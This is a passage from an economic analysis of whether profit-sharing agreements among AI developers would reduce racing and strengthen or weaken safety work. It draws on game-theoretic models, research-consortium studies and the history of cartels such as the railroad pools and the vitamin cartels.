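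In the two-company example, again with a discount factor of 0.9, a defector gains 8 and loses future profits worth 54. If the stakes in one quarter were seven times as high as usual, a defector would gain 56 by racing, more than it would lose, and the agreement would fail. With half of all profit pooled, the stakes would have to be about 14 times as high as usual for it to fail. AI developers could respond as Rotemberg and Saloner's firms do, by agreeing to less restraint when the stakes rise, but that would permit more racing at what might be the most dangerous time. They could instead pool a larger fraction of that quarter's profit, if they trusted the winner to pay.

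Growing stakes do not necessarily hurt an agreement. If profits rise steadily, a company has more future profit to lose by defecting today. But AI developers may expect the growth to lead to a decisive moment, after which one company stays ahead permanently. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, booms are always followed by more ordinary business, but after a decisive moment there may be no chance to punish anyone. If everyone knew when that moment would come, they would all race in the last quarter before it. Since they would race in that quarter anyway, the threat of punishment then would not stop them from racing in the quarter before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter, so they would race from the start.

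An uncertain end date also weakens the agreement, though less than a known one. If the competition has a chance *h* of ending each quarter, regardless of who kept the agreement, a company in effect multiplies its discount factor by 1 − *h*. With a four-quarter lag and no sharing, a 13% chance of ending each quarter would make a company defect even if it cared about the future as much as the present.

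The problem is worse if defecting can end the competition. Suppose a secret sprint gives one company a chance *w* of taking the whole 20 in every later quarter, and otherwise leads to a race in which each earns 4. If *w* is above 37.5%, the defector expects more than 10 a quarter after the sprint, so it will defect however patient it is. If the companies pool half their profit and the winner keeps paying, the threshold rises to 55%. But a company that has won for good no longer needs its rivals' cooperation, so it has little reason to pay them.

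Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies such a contest between two countries that agree to pause AI development while continuing safety research. If one country secretly resumes development and the other doesn't catch it in time, the defector takes control. If the other country catches it in time, both race. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time must be at least (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*), the same fraction that set the patience threshold above. For the two companies, the required chance is 57% without sharing, or 40% if they pool half their profit and even a successful defector pays into the pool.

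The countries also have less time to catch a cheat as the pause continues. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that breaks the agreement can catch up faster. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the paused leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The countries have to monitor each other more intensively to detect cheating in time, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, they would reach that point after 31.8 months. A country with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up if it cheated at the start.

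Gan assumed how much the countries value each outcome, and assumed that overtaking the paused leader is enough to win. The second assumption may be too pessimistic, because in the same simulation a leader that restarts on schedule after three years still reaches the most advanced systems first. Sharing could also extend the time available. By Gan's formula, pooling half of all profit would let the two companies deter cheating with about 40% less monitoring, again assuming that a successful cheater pays its share.

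### How danger can sustain restraint

The argument so far has counted only lost profit as a cost of racing. The best reply to the sceptics is that a race also puts each company's own future at risk. As the previous section explained, Fudenberg and Koh found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this risk can restrain two companies even if they share no profits. Their equations also show how great the risk must be to do so.

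Safety research advances at *g*, a fixed fraction of full speed, and danger arises only when a company gets ahead of it. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research. Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more when they advance together.

If the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety research a company gets, two cutoffs determine what happens:

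- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race. Either can make sure of at least the profit from a joint race by racing itself, and that is more than it would earn by pacing.
- Between that cutoff and (1 − *g*)α, they may race or pace. Both would be better off pacing, but a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its lead and gains only a short period of safety.
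- Above (1 − *g*)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. A company that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the lead it loses.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations sets α to 2, β to 1 and *g* to one half, which are not estimates. The cutoffs then apply to the chance of disaster in the time a racing company would take to double its profit if its rival stood still. If that chance is below 16%, the companies race. Between 16% and 29% they may or may not race, and above 29% constant racing cannot be sustained.

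Ivaldi and colleagues require that firms be willing to carry out a punishment when the time comes. AI companies might not be willing, because punishing a defector by racing also endangers the punisher. In the middle range the threat is believable, since racing is each company's best response to a rival that always races. Each company can therefore pace for as long as the other does, and race forever if the other stops.

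This works only if they notice in time. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that keep new capabilities secret until they deploy them. During a deployment lag of length *L*, a company can race unseen and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which its rival cannot close even if it then starts racing too. Pacing fails at any lag when the danger is low and survives any lag when the danger is high. In the middle range, pacing holds only up to a maximum lag.

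With the same illustrative values and high discount rate, that limit is about a quarter of the profit-doubling time if the danger is 19%, and about 1.8 doubling times if it is 27%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models could shorten or remove the lag.

*Racing to Ruin* is less encouraging. In its model, stopping is permanent, and the rival learns of it only after a random delay. A company that stops first loses ground and remains exposed to its rival's risks until the rival finds out. If the delay is typically long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, even where it would not be one if the rival found out instantly. Both companies also race in every equilibrium if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops.

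Faster news doesn't always help, either. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, it can make the companies less willing to stop together, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. A company finds it worthwhile to stop first only when news becomes faster still.

Both models assume that the companies agree on how dangerous the technology is, but real developers disagree. In the illustration above, a company that put the danger at 10% would want to race even if its rival put it at 40%. The models also include only two companies, and the five leading American developers would find it harder to watch and respond to one another.

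The benefit that profit sharing could add has to be inferred from the two models' equations. One example in *Racing to Ruin* divides a prize according to the companies' relative progress. If the companies can see each other perfectly, they stop at the latest when the hazard reaches 0.8 per unit of time. Splitting the whole prize evenly whatever happens would lower that limit to 0.3, and pooling half the prize would lower it to 0.55.

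In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, profit-sharing would help mainly in the middle range. If companies that are nearly level pool half their profits, the cutoff above which constant racing breaks down falls from 29% to about 20%, because a company that slows down receives part of its rival's gains. At a danger of 19%, the longest lag that pacing can survive rises from a quarter of the profit-doubling time to almost all of it.

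But if the danger were below 16%, pooling half their profits would not stop companies from racing. Two companies racing side by side would earn equal profits, so they would owe each other nothing, and both would earn more than by pacing. The supporters' case therefore holds only for moderate danger, where companies would rather pace together but cannot count on each other to do it. Even there, pooling helps only if the company that gets ahead keeps paying. If it expected to keep everything once it was far enough ahead, the cutoff would return to 29% and the tolerable lag to a quarter of the doubling time.

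## Whether sharing profits strengthens or weakens safety work

A profit-sharing agreement could make AI more dangerous even if every developer honors it. In most of the models that supporters rely on, companies give up safety for speed, so a company that races less is automatically safer. But safety also depends on work that someone has to fund, including testing AI systems, fixing their flaws and protecting them from theft. A company that has promised away much of its own profit, and expects a share of everyone else's, may have less reason to fund that work.

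### Keeping a third of the gain

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analyzed groups whose members divide what they produce together. In the setting Border (2004) describes in *Moral hazard in teams*, each member chooses how hard to work, and the others see only the team's total output. If three members split the output equally, each receives a third of whatever their own extra effort adds but bears the full burden of that effort, so they all work less than the group would like. No other way of dividing the output solves this, because each member would have to gain a full dollar from every dollar they add, which would mean paying out three dollars for each one added.

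Suppose three developers can each buy safety in steps of $100 million. The first step raises a developer's expected profit by $600 million, because it makes a costly accident less likely. Later steps add $400 million, $250 million, $140 million, $80 million and $45 million. A developer that keeps all its profit will take four steps, since the fifth costs more than it brings in. If the three pool all their profits and split them equally, each keeps a third of the gain from its own safety spending. The third step is then worth $83 million to it, so it stops after two. Each developer that stops there saves $200 million in costs, but the group loses $390 million in expected profit. If the developers pool half their profits, each keeps two thirds of its own gain and takes three steps.

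This assumes that each developer pays for its own safety work. If the companies deduct safety spending before they share their profits, a developer's two rivals pay two thirds of the cost and receive two thirds of the gain, so the developer has no reason to cut back. It may spend more than it would alone, because it also receives part of the benefit its findings bring to the others. The table shows how much each developer spends if they pool everything, first when its findings help only itself and then when each rival benefits half as much as it does.

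| What the developers pool | Findings help only the developer | Each rival gets half the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400 million | $400 million |
| Gains, with each paying its own safety costs | $200 million | $300 million |
| Profit after safety costs | $400 million | $500 million |

The free-riding objection is therefore strongest against a revenue share, which ignores costs, and weakest against a joint company. But if costs are deducted, a developer could label ordinary engineering as safety work and have its rivals pay for most of it. A company that assigns its best researchers to safety also loses whatever else they would have invented, and it can't charge the others for this loss because it doesn't appear in the accounts.

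Holmstrom's remedy is an outsider who can take money away from the group. If the team misses its target, the outsider takes some of what remains, so each member stands to lose much more by slacking than their share of the missing output. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that this produces the ideal amount of effort if the members don't mind risk, but not always if they do. For risk-averse members, he considers a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone except one person when the result is poor. No other contract that keeps all the money in the team achieves the ideal effort in a wider range of cases.

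AI developers could copy the first version by agreeing to forfeit part of the pool to a public fund whenever an auditor finds that safety work has fallen short. They would have to agree in advance on what the auditor measures. They would also have to make the forfeit hard to cancel, because after a shortfall they would all prefer to keep the money.

### Competing to be safer

Companies also do safety work to win customers from one another, and sharing profits weakens the reward for being more reliable just as it weakens the reward for hurrying. Suppose an accident at one developer would move $10 billion of profit to a more careful rival. If the two have pooled half their profits, the careful company gains only $5 billion and the careless one loses only $5 billion. If they have pooled all their profits, the accident moves no money between them.

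How much profit-sharing weakens the incentive to prevent a failure depends on whether customers would notice it. A bank that buys an AI system will probably notice if it leaks account details or makes costly mistakes, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent such failures, which sharing would weaken. The bank is much less likely to notice a hidden flaw that could one day contribute to a catastrophe. Developers therefore already have little commercial incentive to prevent the rare disasters that most worry supporters of profit-sharing, and sharing would reduce that incentive less than the incentive to prevent everyday failures.

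### Who would control the money

Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argued that promising profits to the public could make a race worse because of the incentives it gives the people who run the companies. A founder who still owns 10% of an AI company has a claim on 10% of its profits. If the company has promised half its profits to good causes and the founder can choose the causes, the founder's own claim falls to 5%, but they also direct the promised 50%. They can't spend that money on themselves, but they could spend it on political projects, and many technology executives have strong and conflicting political views.

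By this argument, winning becomes more valuable to a chief executive and losing becomes worse. The losing executives would see a rival spend an enormous sum on causes they might oppose. Losing executives whose savings include shares in the winning company would also gain less from its success, because the clause takes money from ordinary shareholders.

If the prize is $100 billion, the founder gives up $5 billion of personal wealth and gains control of $50 billion. The clause makes winning more attractive to the founder only if controlling a dollar is worth more to them than owning ten cents. That seems plausible for someone who already has more money than they can spend.

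One reader, Raemon, replied that they had assumed the money would go out as something like direct cash payments to the poor, and agreed that letting a chief executive direct it would be bad. Misha Yagudin asked whether board oversight would fix the problem. Larks thought it would stop only gross abuses, since many technology founders hold shares with extra votes or have boards full of friends. Ben West pointed out that the original windfall proposal would pay the money into a trust that the developer doesn't control. Larks accepted this, but knew of no company that had made such a promise and set up a legally binding trust, and expected management to have a large say in designing one.

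The objection therefore applies to badly written clauses. Larks suggested naming the beneficiaries in advance, ideally the same ones for every company, and listed the investors in all the companies building advanced AI as one option. That is close to profit sharing, and Larks noted that it might reduce the incentive to race but was probably an antitrust violation. Under a profit-sharing agreement, the winner's chief executive would have no say in how the rivals used their payments, but the rivals' executives would, and a simple agreement would not stop them from spending the money on developing their next model faster.

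### When working together means more research

Although the free-riding argument counts against any kind of shared effort, *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) showed that cooperation can increase research, depending on how much of one company's research benefits the other.

In their model, two companies sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do, and then how much to sell. A company that does an amount of research *x* lowers its own cost per unit by *x* and its rival's by β*x*. The spillover, β, is the fraction of the benefit that reaches the rival without payment. It is 0 if research stays secret and 1 if the rival gains as much as the company that did the work. Research costs a company γ*x*²/2 in total, so each further increase costs more than the last.

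The price falls by *b* for each extra unit sold. Let *m* be the difference between the highest price that any customer would pay and the cost per unit before any research. If the companies plan their research separately, each does

*x* = *m*(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they choose research together to maximize their combined profit, but still compete for customers, each does

*x* = *m*(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²].

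The second formula is the first with 1 + β in place of 2 − β. The two terms are equal when β is one half. Companies do more research when working together than separately if β is above one half, and less if it is below.

A company's research affects its rival in two ways. It helps the rival by lowering its costs by β*x*, but hurts it by making the company a stronger competitor. In the model, the rival's sales change in proportion to 2β − 1, so the research helps the rival overall only if β exceeds one half. Companies that plan separately ignore both effects. When they plan together, they do more of the research that helps the other and less of the research that hurts it.

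The next table shows the results for *m* = 90, *b* = 1 and γ = 2. The last column uses d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formula for companies that also set their sales jointly instead of competing for customers.

| Spillover β | Research planned separately | Research planned together | Research and sales planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 11.3 | 12.9 |
| 0.25 | 23.1 | 15.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 23.5 |
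| 0.75 | 16.5 | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| 1 | 12.9 | 36.0 | 45.0 |

When spillovers are high, companies that coordinate both research and sales do the most research because they keep more of what it earns, but customers benefit less from it. At a spillover of 1, the two companies together sell 108 units if they cooperate only on research and 90 if they also coordinate sales. If developers pool all their profits, each benefits when another raises its prices, which pushes them toward coordinating sales too, as in the last column.

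### Shared safety findings and private capabilities

Any conclusion about AI is an inference, because the model covers production costs rather than accidents. In a 1990 correction to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin discussed what determines the spillover rate, β. They expected general research to spill over more than applied development, because a company has more trouble keeping the benefits of general research to itself.

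Some safety research is general in this sense. A method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users may well work on other companies' models. Preventing an accident also helps rivals, who might otherwise face frightened customers and hurried new laws. But developers try to keep capability findings, such as a cheaper way to train a model, to themselves. If β is above one half for safety research and below it for capability research, cooperation should increase safety research and reduce capability research, as supporters of profit sharing want.

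But much safety work is specific to one company. Guarding its model files, monitoring its AI agents and testing a product the week before release do little for other companies. For these tasks β is near zero, so pooling profits would tend to reduce the effort each company puts into them. An agreement could therefore improve published safety research while making each company's testing less careful.

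A profit-sharing agreement can also raise the spillover rate, β. In their 1990 correction, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin noted that spillovers are higher among members of a research agreement than between members and outsiders, and reach 1 if the members communicate perfectly, for example in integrated laboratories. Developers that share profits could also promise to share their safety findings. They would have more reason to keep that promise than developers that don't share profits, because each would earn something from its rivals' success.

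### Partial shares

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin compared full cooperation with none. López and Vives (2016), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, studied the cases in between, in which companies own parts of one another or have investors in common. A manager in their model maximizes the company's own profit plus λ times the profits of its rivals. With λ at 0 the companies are independent, and with λ at 1 they act as a cartel.

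A profit-sharing agreement has the same effect. If *n* companies pool a fraction *f* of all their profits, then

λ = (*f/n*) / (1 − *f* + *f/n*),

which is 1 minus the enmity from the supporters' case. Pooling half gives a λ of one third for two companies, one quarter for three and one sixth for five.

For *n* companies facing demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, López and Vives found that a higher λ increases research if β is above 1/(*n* + 1). The threshold is one third for two companies and one sixth for five. It is lower than d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's because companies in this version choose research and sales at the same time. Rivals don't see a company's research before deciding how much to sell, so the company has no incentive to use research to make them sell less, an incentive that profit-sharing would otherwise remove.

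The low threshold strengthens the case that sharing profits would increase safety research, but it also makes it less likely that sharing would slow capability research. Capability findings leak too, because researchers change employers and rivals study each other's products. In López and Vives's model, sharing profits would lead five companies to do more capability research if a fifth of the value of their findings leaked to each rival. However, the model doesn't include a contest for a prize, and the supporters' case depends on profit-sharing weakening that contest. A weaker contest would reduce capability research, but neither model shows whether this reduction would outweigh the increase.

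More research doesn't necessarily benefit customers. In one of López and Vives's examples with six companies, a higher λ increases research once the spillover β exceeds about 0.14. Allowing some shared ownership benefits companies and customers combined once β exceeds 0.4, but customers gain only when it exceeds 0.91. Below that, weaker competition lets the companies sell less at higher prices, which hurts customers more than the savings from research help them. López and Vives cite estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 for the average spillover across industries, with wide variation.

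They also proved that every company's profit rises with λ, even when spillovers are so low that raising λ reduces research. Developers might therefore be eager to sign an agreement that reduced their safety work, so their eagerness would not be evidence that the agreement benefited anyone else.

### What happened when rivals did research together

Companies have cooperated on research far more often than they have pooled profits, so most of the evidence comes from research joint ventures. The best-known is Sematech, which 14 American chipmakers and the US government set up in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods. The government provided roughly half of its budget of about $200 million a year. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

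Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two hypotheses about Sematech. The first was that it committed members to research that helps the whole industry, which could raise their total spending by up to 1% of sales. The second was that it let members share results that each would otherwise have paid for separately, so they could spend less and learn just as much. They compared 71 American chip companies, including six of Sematech's 14 members, between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for each company's age, earlier spending and other lasting characteristics, and for good and bad years in the industry.

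Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. At 1.4 percent of sales, the reduction was about $300 million in 1991, or 9 percent of the research spending of all the companies in the sample. Members' profits rose relative to those of other companies, as one would expect if members were getting the same knowledge for less money. Irwin and Klenow could not tell whether members' productivity also improved.

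The estimate is limited because companies chose whether to join, and because the method shows only how members' spending changed relative to that of non-members, which Sematech might also have affected. Irwin and Klenow also wrote to all 14 current and former members. Of the five that answered, three reported no effect on their research spending and two said they had been able to spend less. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* describes the estimated reduction as small and of only marginal statistical significance.

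Sematech's experience suggests that a 9% cut in safety spending at AI companies could be harmless if they had merely stopped duplicating one another's work. When five chip companies each develop the same etching process, four of them waste their money. But some duplication in safety work is worth paying for, because an AI company that looks for dangerous behavior in its own way may find something that the others missed.

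The Japanese government sponsored research consortia on a much larger scale. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied about 145 of them from the years 1980 to 1992. They counted participants' patents in the technologies each consortium worked on, before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar companies that hadn't taken part. In the strictest comparison, participation raised patenting by about 5%.

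The gains were larger when the research was basic and when participants worked in similar areas of technology, so that each could use what the others learned. They were generally smaller when the participants sold competing products, though this result was less certain. These patterns fit the theory well. They are encouraging for joint work on the basic science of AI safety, though the gains could be smaller because frontier developers compete for the same customers.

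*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1997) found that frequent participants in consortia spent more on research, the opposite of Irwin and Klenow's result. The effect of cooperation on research spending evidently depends on the project.

The 2002 study also found what looks like free riding. Before 1990, many of the consortia owned the patents that came directly from their joint research. Participants' patenting lead over other companies shrank between about the fourth and eighth years, when most projects were ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspected that companies had held back useful discoveries until they could patent them for themselves, although companies may simply have needed time to build on what they had learned. If they were right, pooling the rewards led companies to delay their findings. An AI developer might do the same with a safety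 method that would also make its next product more attractive.

### Joint ventures as cover for collusion

Meetings about research also give rivals a chance to discuss prices. In *Collusion through Joint R&D*, Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010) looked for signs of such collusion among American research ventures registered under a 1984 law that promised gentler antitrust treatment. They used members' market shares as the test. Those shares should rise if a venture lowers its members' production costs, but fall if members use it to collude, because they will sell less in order to raise prices and lose customers to outsiders.

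Companies in ventures with firms that weren't competitors gained market share, while companies in ventures with direct competitors tended to lose it, so the average change was small. The loss was clearest for large networks, which companies form by belonging to several ventures at once. Duso and colleagues estimated that a network becomes a problem when it includes 18% or more of a company's direct competitors. If the five leading American AI developers are one another's only direct competitors, an agreement between any two of them exceeds that threshold, because each partner makes up 25% of the other's competitors.

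Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* takes a different approach, studying ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the US government revised its leniency program, which lets a cartel member escape prosecution by confessing first. The revision made collusion riskier but didn't directly change the benefits of joint research. IPdigIT's *Is R&D cooperation a steppingstone to collusion* (2013) explains that if companies formed ventures only for research, the revision should not have affected how many they joined. In a 2019 version of the study, Sovinsky and Helland found that the probability of joining a venture fell by 30% on average. This doesn't prove that any particular venture was a cover for collusion, and another change around the same time could have contributed to the drop. Together with the market-share evidence, though, it suggests that a substantial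 minority of ventures between rivals served partly to coordinate prices.

Neither study measured safety. The danger in their findings is higher prices for AI, a much smaller harm than a catastrophe. People who think the risk of catastrophe is high might accept higher prices in exchange for lowering it. For them, the more serious question is whether rivals have ever used cooperation to hold safety back.

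### When carmakers agreed to do less

Carmakers have agreed not to compete on cleaner exhausts at least once, and possibly twice. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort against air pollution, and in 1955 they had agreed to license their pollution-control patents to one another without charge.

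According to the complaint, the carmakers had also agreed to install new equipment only on dates that suited all of them. They could have fitted a device that captures crankcase fumes nationwide for the 1962 model year, and at least some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers managed to fit their own equipment to the 1966 models. They settled in October 1969 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The consent decree barred them from such agreements and required them to license the patents to others free of charge.

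In the second case, the companies admitted what they had done. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The three had met for more than five years to discuss a system that cleans exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. Among other things, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, which limited how much of the liquid it could use. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The cartel did not fix prices, and the Commission described it as the first cartel case based only on limits to technical development.

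The Commission also told the companies that they could standardize the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop dosing software together. These projects gave each company something to use, whereas the unlawful agreement limited how well any of them would use the same technology. Sematech was acceptable by this distinction, because it placed no limit on the research that its members did on their own.

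The smog case also exposes a weakness in applying d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model to safety. In the model, research lowers costs and raises profits, and high spillovers lead cooperating companies to do more of it. The carmakers had made spillovers very high by licensing their patents to one another for free. But smog equipment raised the cost of a car, and most of the benefit went to people who breathed the air rather than the buyer. The companies' joint profit was therefore highest when they did as little pollution control as they could get away with.

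Whether cooperation helps AI safety therefore depends partly on who suffers when a system fails. As in Gan's model, developers that pool all their profits take one another's losses into account, but not harm to the public. Competition can help reduce public harm, because one company may adopt a precaution to look better than the rest, and regulators can then ask why the others haven't. If the companies had pooled all their profits, each would gain little by going first, so this could stop happening without any secret meetings.

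A profit-sharing agreement could guard against this by setting a minimum for safety work and letting every company exceed it. The companies could share test methods and findings, and outside auditors could check each company's own testing. The agreement should not cover joint decisions about when to introduce a precaution, or joint statements to regulators about what is technically possible. In California, it took manufacturers outside the agreement to show that the carmakers' date was too late. If every company able to build frontier AI signed the agreement, regulators would have no comparable outside company to ask.

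## Whether cheating can be seen and punished: the record of cartels

The carmakers that limited their diesel exhaust systems kept meeting for more than five years, although no court would have enforced their agreement. Many other illegal agreements have lasted longer. Members of a secret cartel can't sue one another, so they need their own ways to detect cheating and respond to it. AI developers that shared profits might also have to police one another, but they would have to monitor research as well as sales.

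### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews research on cartels from the nineteenth century onward. The average duration in these studies ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and a few lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

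*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examines 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a range of 1 to 29.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities investigating another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| A customer's complaint to the authorities | 7 | 4.0 |
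| Other investigations, including those that whistleblowers started | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's confession in return for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Growing competition from outsiders | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Only six cartels ended mainly because of cheating, but confessing is also a way of defecting. If confessions count, defection by members ended 23 of the 79 cartels whose reason for ending is known, or 29%. Rhône-Poulenc, a French company facing charges for fixing vitamin prices, confessed to another cartel in methionine, a feed additive, when that cartel no longer had much effect on prices. It kept quiet about a third cartel, in methylglucamine, which was still profitable.

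The 2006 review found a similar pattern in 19 industries that historians and economists had studied closely. Competition from new entrants ended just over a third of the cartels in those industries, disagreements over terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. In larger historical samples, cheating and disagreement together ended between 24% and 59% of cartels.

Cartels with more members did not break up sooner, either in the 81 cases or in earlier studies of the same kind. This is surprising because, in theory, each extra member makes cheating more tempting. Levenstein and Suslow suggest that large cartels survived because trade associations organized them. Five AI developers would therefore not necessarily be too many for an agreement, but they would probably need someone to run it.

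These figures come mainly from cartels that authorities caught, and the bias could go either way. Cartels that fall apart within a few months may never attract attention, and leaving them out makes the average duration too high. Undiscovered cartels are also missing, and some of those may have lasted longest. Prosecutors also date a cartel from the first meeting they can prove, which may be years after it began. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers a larger sample of more than 500 American cartels, but it too includes only those that the government had prosecuted.

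Legal cartels had less reason to hide, so they may be a better guide to an agreement that AI developers signed openly. The Japanese export cartels in one sample had active government support and lasted 10 years on average. But lasting a long time doesn't prove that a cartel worked, because some cartels met for years with little effect on prices. AI developers could likewise renew a profit-sharing agreement every year while they all kept racing each other.

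### Paying compensation instead of starting a price war

Only 19% of the 81 cartels retaliated against a cheating member, although nearly all the theory of cartels concerns the threat of punishment. A third had agreed in advance on how a company that sold more than its quota would compensate the others, and about 80% exchanged sales figures.

Levenstein and Suslow estimated the yearly risk that a cartel would break up on its own, meaning through cheating, outside competition or a member's confession. The risk was 86% lower for cartels with a compensation plan and about four times as high for those that retaliated. It was also more than three times as high when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, since a company close to bankruptcy can't wait for future profits. An AI developer that depended on raising new money every few months could be similarly unreliable.

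The estimate probably exaggerates the effect of compensation. Levenstein and Suslow counted a cartel as having a compensation plan if it ever used one, and a cartel that lasted 15 years had more time to devise one than a cartel that lasted two. Members that trusted one another may also have been more willing to adopt a plan. The same counting method would tend to make retaliation look helpful, because long-lived cartels had more time to retaliate. Yet retaliation was associated with breakup, most likely because it was a sign of deeper disagreements.

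Compensation plans are a limited form of profit sharing, in which a company that takes more than its agreed share of the market gives up some or all of the gain. Their success is the best evidence from cartels that profit sharing can sustain an agreement. Whether it would do so among AI developers depends on what the members can measure.

### Railroads: published figures and price wars

American railroads tried several kinds of pool in the nineteenth century. In the Iowa Pool, which began in 1870, three railroads between Chicago and Omaha each kept about half their revenue from shared traffic to cover costs and divided the rest equally. It lasted more than a decade. Other pools divided the freight instead, giving each railroad a fixed share.

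The best-studied of the traffic pools is the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. In the 1880s it had three to five members and set an official rate and each company's share. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013) explain in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* that the *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* published weekly reports on how the cartel was working. A railroad could therefore learn quickly that it was losing traffic, but not whether a rival had secretly cut its rate.

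The railroads punished cheating with a price war. Over the period, the official rate ranged from 12.5 to 40 cents per 100 pounds of grain. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether changes in costs and demand alone could explain the movements in prices and shipments. He found that they could not, and that the railroads had switched between cooperating and competing. By his estimate, they cooperated in 246 of 328 weeks, or three quarters of the time.

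According to reports from the time, the agreement was working in only 203 weeks. The yearly totals imply that the two sources disagree about at least 57 individual weeks. Even with weekly figures on a simple product, it was hard to tell when the agreement was working.

The price wars do not seem to have been responses to cheating. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison 1994) found some support for Green and Porter's theory, in which unexpectedly weak demand sets off a price war even if everyone has been honest. It also found little evidence that suspicious changes in each railroad's share of traffic had started the wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the wars to surprises in the price of grain in New York.

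Price wars were an expensive way to keep order. Grain brokers learned to store their grain in Chicago until the next price war made it cheaper to ship. Northern railroad pools generally lasted two to five years before secret cheating or new competitors broke them up. Southern pools lasted about three times as long as the Joint Executive Committee's periods of cooperation, possibly because the southern lines competed less directly.

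### Sugar: hearings and mild penalties

The Sugar Institute, a trade association that American sugar refiners set up in the late 1920s, handled suspected cheating differently. Its members agreed to sell only at prices and on terms they had publicly announced. They had to watch for secret favors to customers, such as discounts or free storage.

Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied how the Institute worked from the inside, and Levenstein and Suslow summarize their findings. The refiners met every week. A refiner accused of cheating could defend itself with facts or by showing that the accusation made no sense. The refiners wrote new rules as members found ways around the old ones. Outside the South, the others usually ignored or matched a violation, and they did not abandon the agreement or start a general price war.

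Matching a discount takes away most of what the cheater gained without destroying everyone else's profits. It also limits the losses when an accusation is mistaken. Steelmakers in the 1930s responded similarly to unexpected drops in demand, competing somewhat harder for short periods.

A hearing could also help AI developers tell an honest discovery from a secret sprint. In the earlier example of two developers, false alarms lowered the average value of the agreement from 10 to 7.2 a quarter. If hearings cleared up nine out of ten false alarms, the value would rise to about 9.5. Hearings would also have to catch actual cheating, which would require the accused developer to open its research records to someone the others trusted.

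### Lysine and vitamins: buying back the excess

In the 1990s, the makers of lysine (a feed additive), citric acid and several vitamins divided their world markets by quota. They told one another how much they had sold and afterward compensated for departures from the quotas. In the citric acid cartel, managers exchanged sales figures every month. A company that had sold more than its quota by the end of the year had to buy citric acid the next year from a company that had sold less than its quota. The vitamin A producers first asked a company that was ahead of its quota to slow its sales, and it had to buy from the others only if it was still well ahead at the end of the year.

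Suppose a vitamin costs $2 a kilogram to make and the cartel price is $3. One company secretly cuts its price to $2.80 and sells an extra million kilograms, earning $800,000 in profit. At the end of the year it must buy a million kilograms from its rivals at $3 instead of making them for $2. That costs it an extra $1 million, so it loses $200,000 by cheating. If it had sold the extra million kilograms at the full price because a customer happened to need more, it would have broken even.

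The buy-back therefore removes the gain from cheating without anyone having to decide whether the company cheated or was lucky. An honest company breaks even and no price war follows, so the buy-back works much better than the railroads' method.

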